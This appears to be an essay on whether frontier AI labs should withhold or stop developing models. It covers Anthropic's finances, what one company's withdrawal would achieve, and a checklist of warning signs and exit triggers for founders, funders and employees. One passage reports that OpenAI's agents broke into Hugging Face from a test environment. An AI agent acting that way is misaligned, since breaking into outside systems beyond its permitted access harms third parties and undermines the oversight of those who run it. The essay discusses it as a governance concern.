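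Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and some discussed keeping future models for internal use. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

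Anthropic is right about that. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, not from a product. A company can also use a secret model to build a stronger one, while outsiders lose the chance to examine it. Withholding a model protects people from misuse by customers, but it lowers the other risks only if the company also limits what the model can do internally.

### What one company's withdrawal would achieve

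In Gan's model, one firm that almost ended its capability research had about a quarter of the effect of a rule binding all three firms. The real effect would depend on what happened to the company's staff, computing power and models. If its researchers joined a rival and its suppliers sold the same chips to someone else, the race might barely slow. If it kept its staff on safety research, kept paying for its computing power and kept its models secure, rivals would gain much less.

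Anthropic could afford to pause for a few months. Zinner puts its commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Even with no income, the $117 billion Anthropic expects to keep from the listing and private sale would cover bills at that rate for about 20 months (117 / 70.7 × 12). This estimate excludes salaries and any increase in the bills. A permanent withdrawal would mean renegotiating most of the $900 billion.

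The filing suggests that Anthropic won't slow down alone. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will accept evaluators inside its offices but thinks any slowdown in frontier development has to be industry-wide. Its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this.

A withdrawal could still do good by persuading others. Legislators might believe a company that gave up billions of dollars, especially if it published the test results behind its decision. But a company can make that sacrifice only once, and it would lose the access and influence that Karnofsky values. It would give up less by making a conditional offer. It could promise to stop within 30 days if named rivals did the same under outside inspection, and publish the terms now. If the rivals refused, the offer would not slow anyone, but legislators could use the terms as a draft law.

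### A checklist for founders, funders and employees

People are better at judging whether an AI organisation raises or lowers catastrophic risk before they have money, colleagues and a reputation at stake. Before they commit, founders, funders and employees should write down what would change their minds about the organisation, date it and give a copy to someone with no stake in it.

These signs should prompt a closer look:

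- The people who worked on the hardest safety problem have moved to a product, and nobody has replaced them.
- Leaders relaxed a safety rule shortly before a model would have broken it.
- An independent director's seat has been empty for more than three months.
- Outside evaluators have lost access, or reports that would embarrass a major customer have stopped appearing.
- Leaders justify each step towards speed by the good they will do later, but can't say when.

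A review once a year is enough for most nonprofits and safety companies, but a frontier developer needs one every six months. Every organisation should also hold one before a funding round, a change of legal form or a share listing, and whenever its staff has doubled since the last review.

The triggers should name an event, a date and an action:

| Who | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Founder of a research group | After two years, no outsider has changed a decision because of the work, and the group has missed the research results it promised | Publish what failed, return unspent money and close |
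| Founder of a company | The expected acceleration exceeds the break-even point, which was 20 days for Halyard | Drop the product or method responsible within three months |
| Funder | The organisation changes its purpose or removes an independent director without consent | Withhold the next instalment |
| Employee | Leaders release a model that failed a test their own policy treats as decisive, or ask staff to hide a result | Object in writing, then leave within a month if nothing changes |
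| Employee | The job has moved from safety research to making models more capable | Leave, unless they would accept the new job as an outsider |

Employees should work out how much money they would lose by leaving before they face the decision. Someone with $2 million of shares due over the next two years gives up about $83,000 for each month they leave early, and will find reasons to stay. They can weaken that incentive by keeping a year's living costs in savings and deciding in advance how much money is enough. They should also read any exit agreement before signing it, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have used agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising them.
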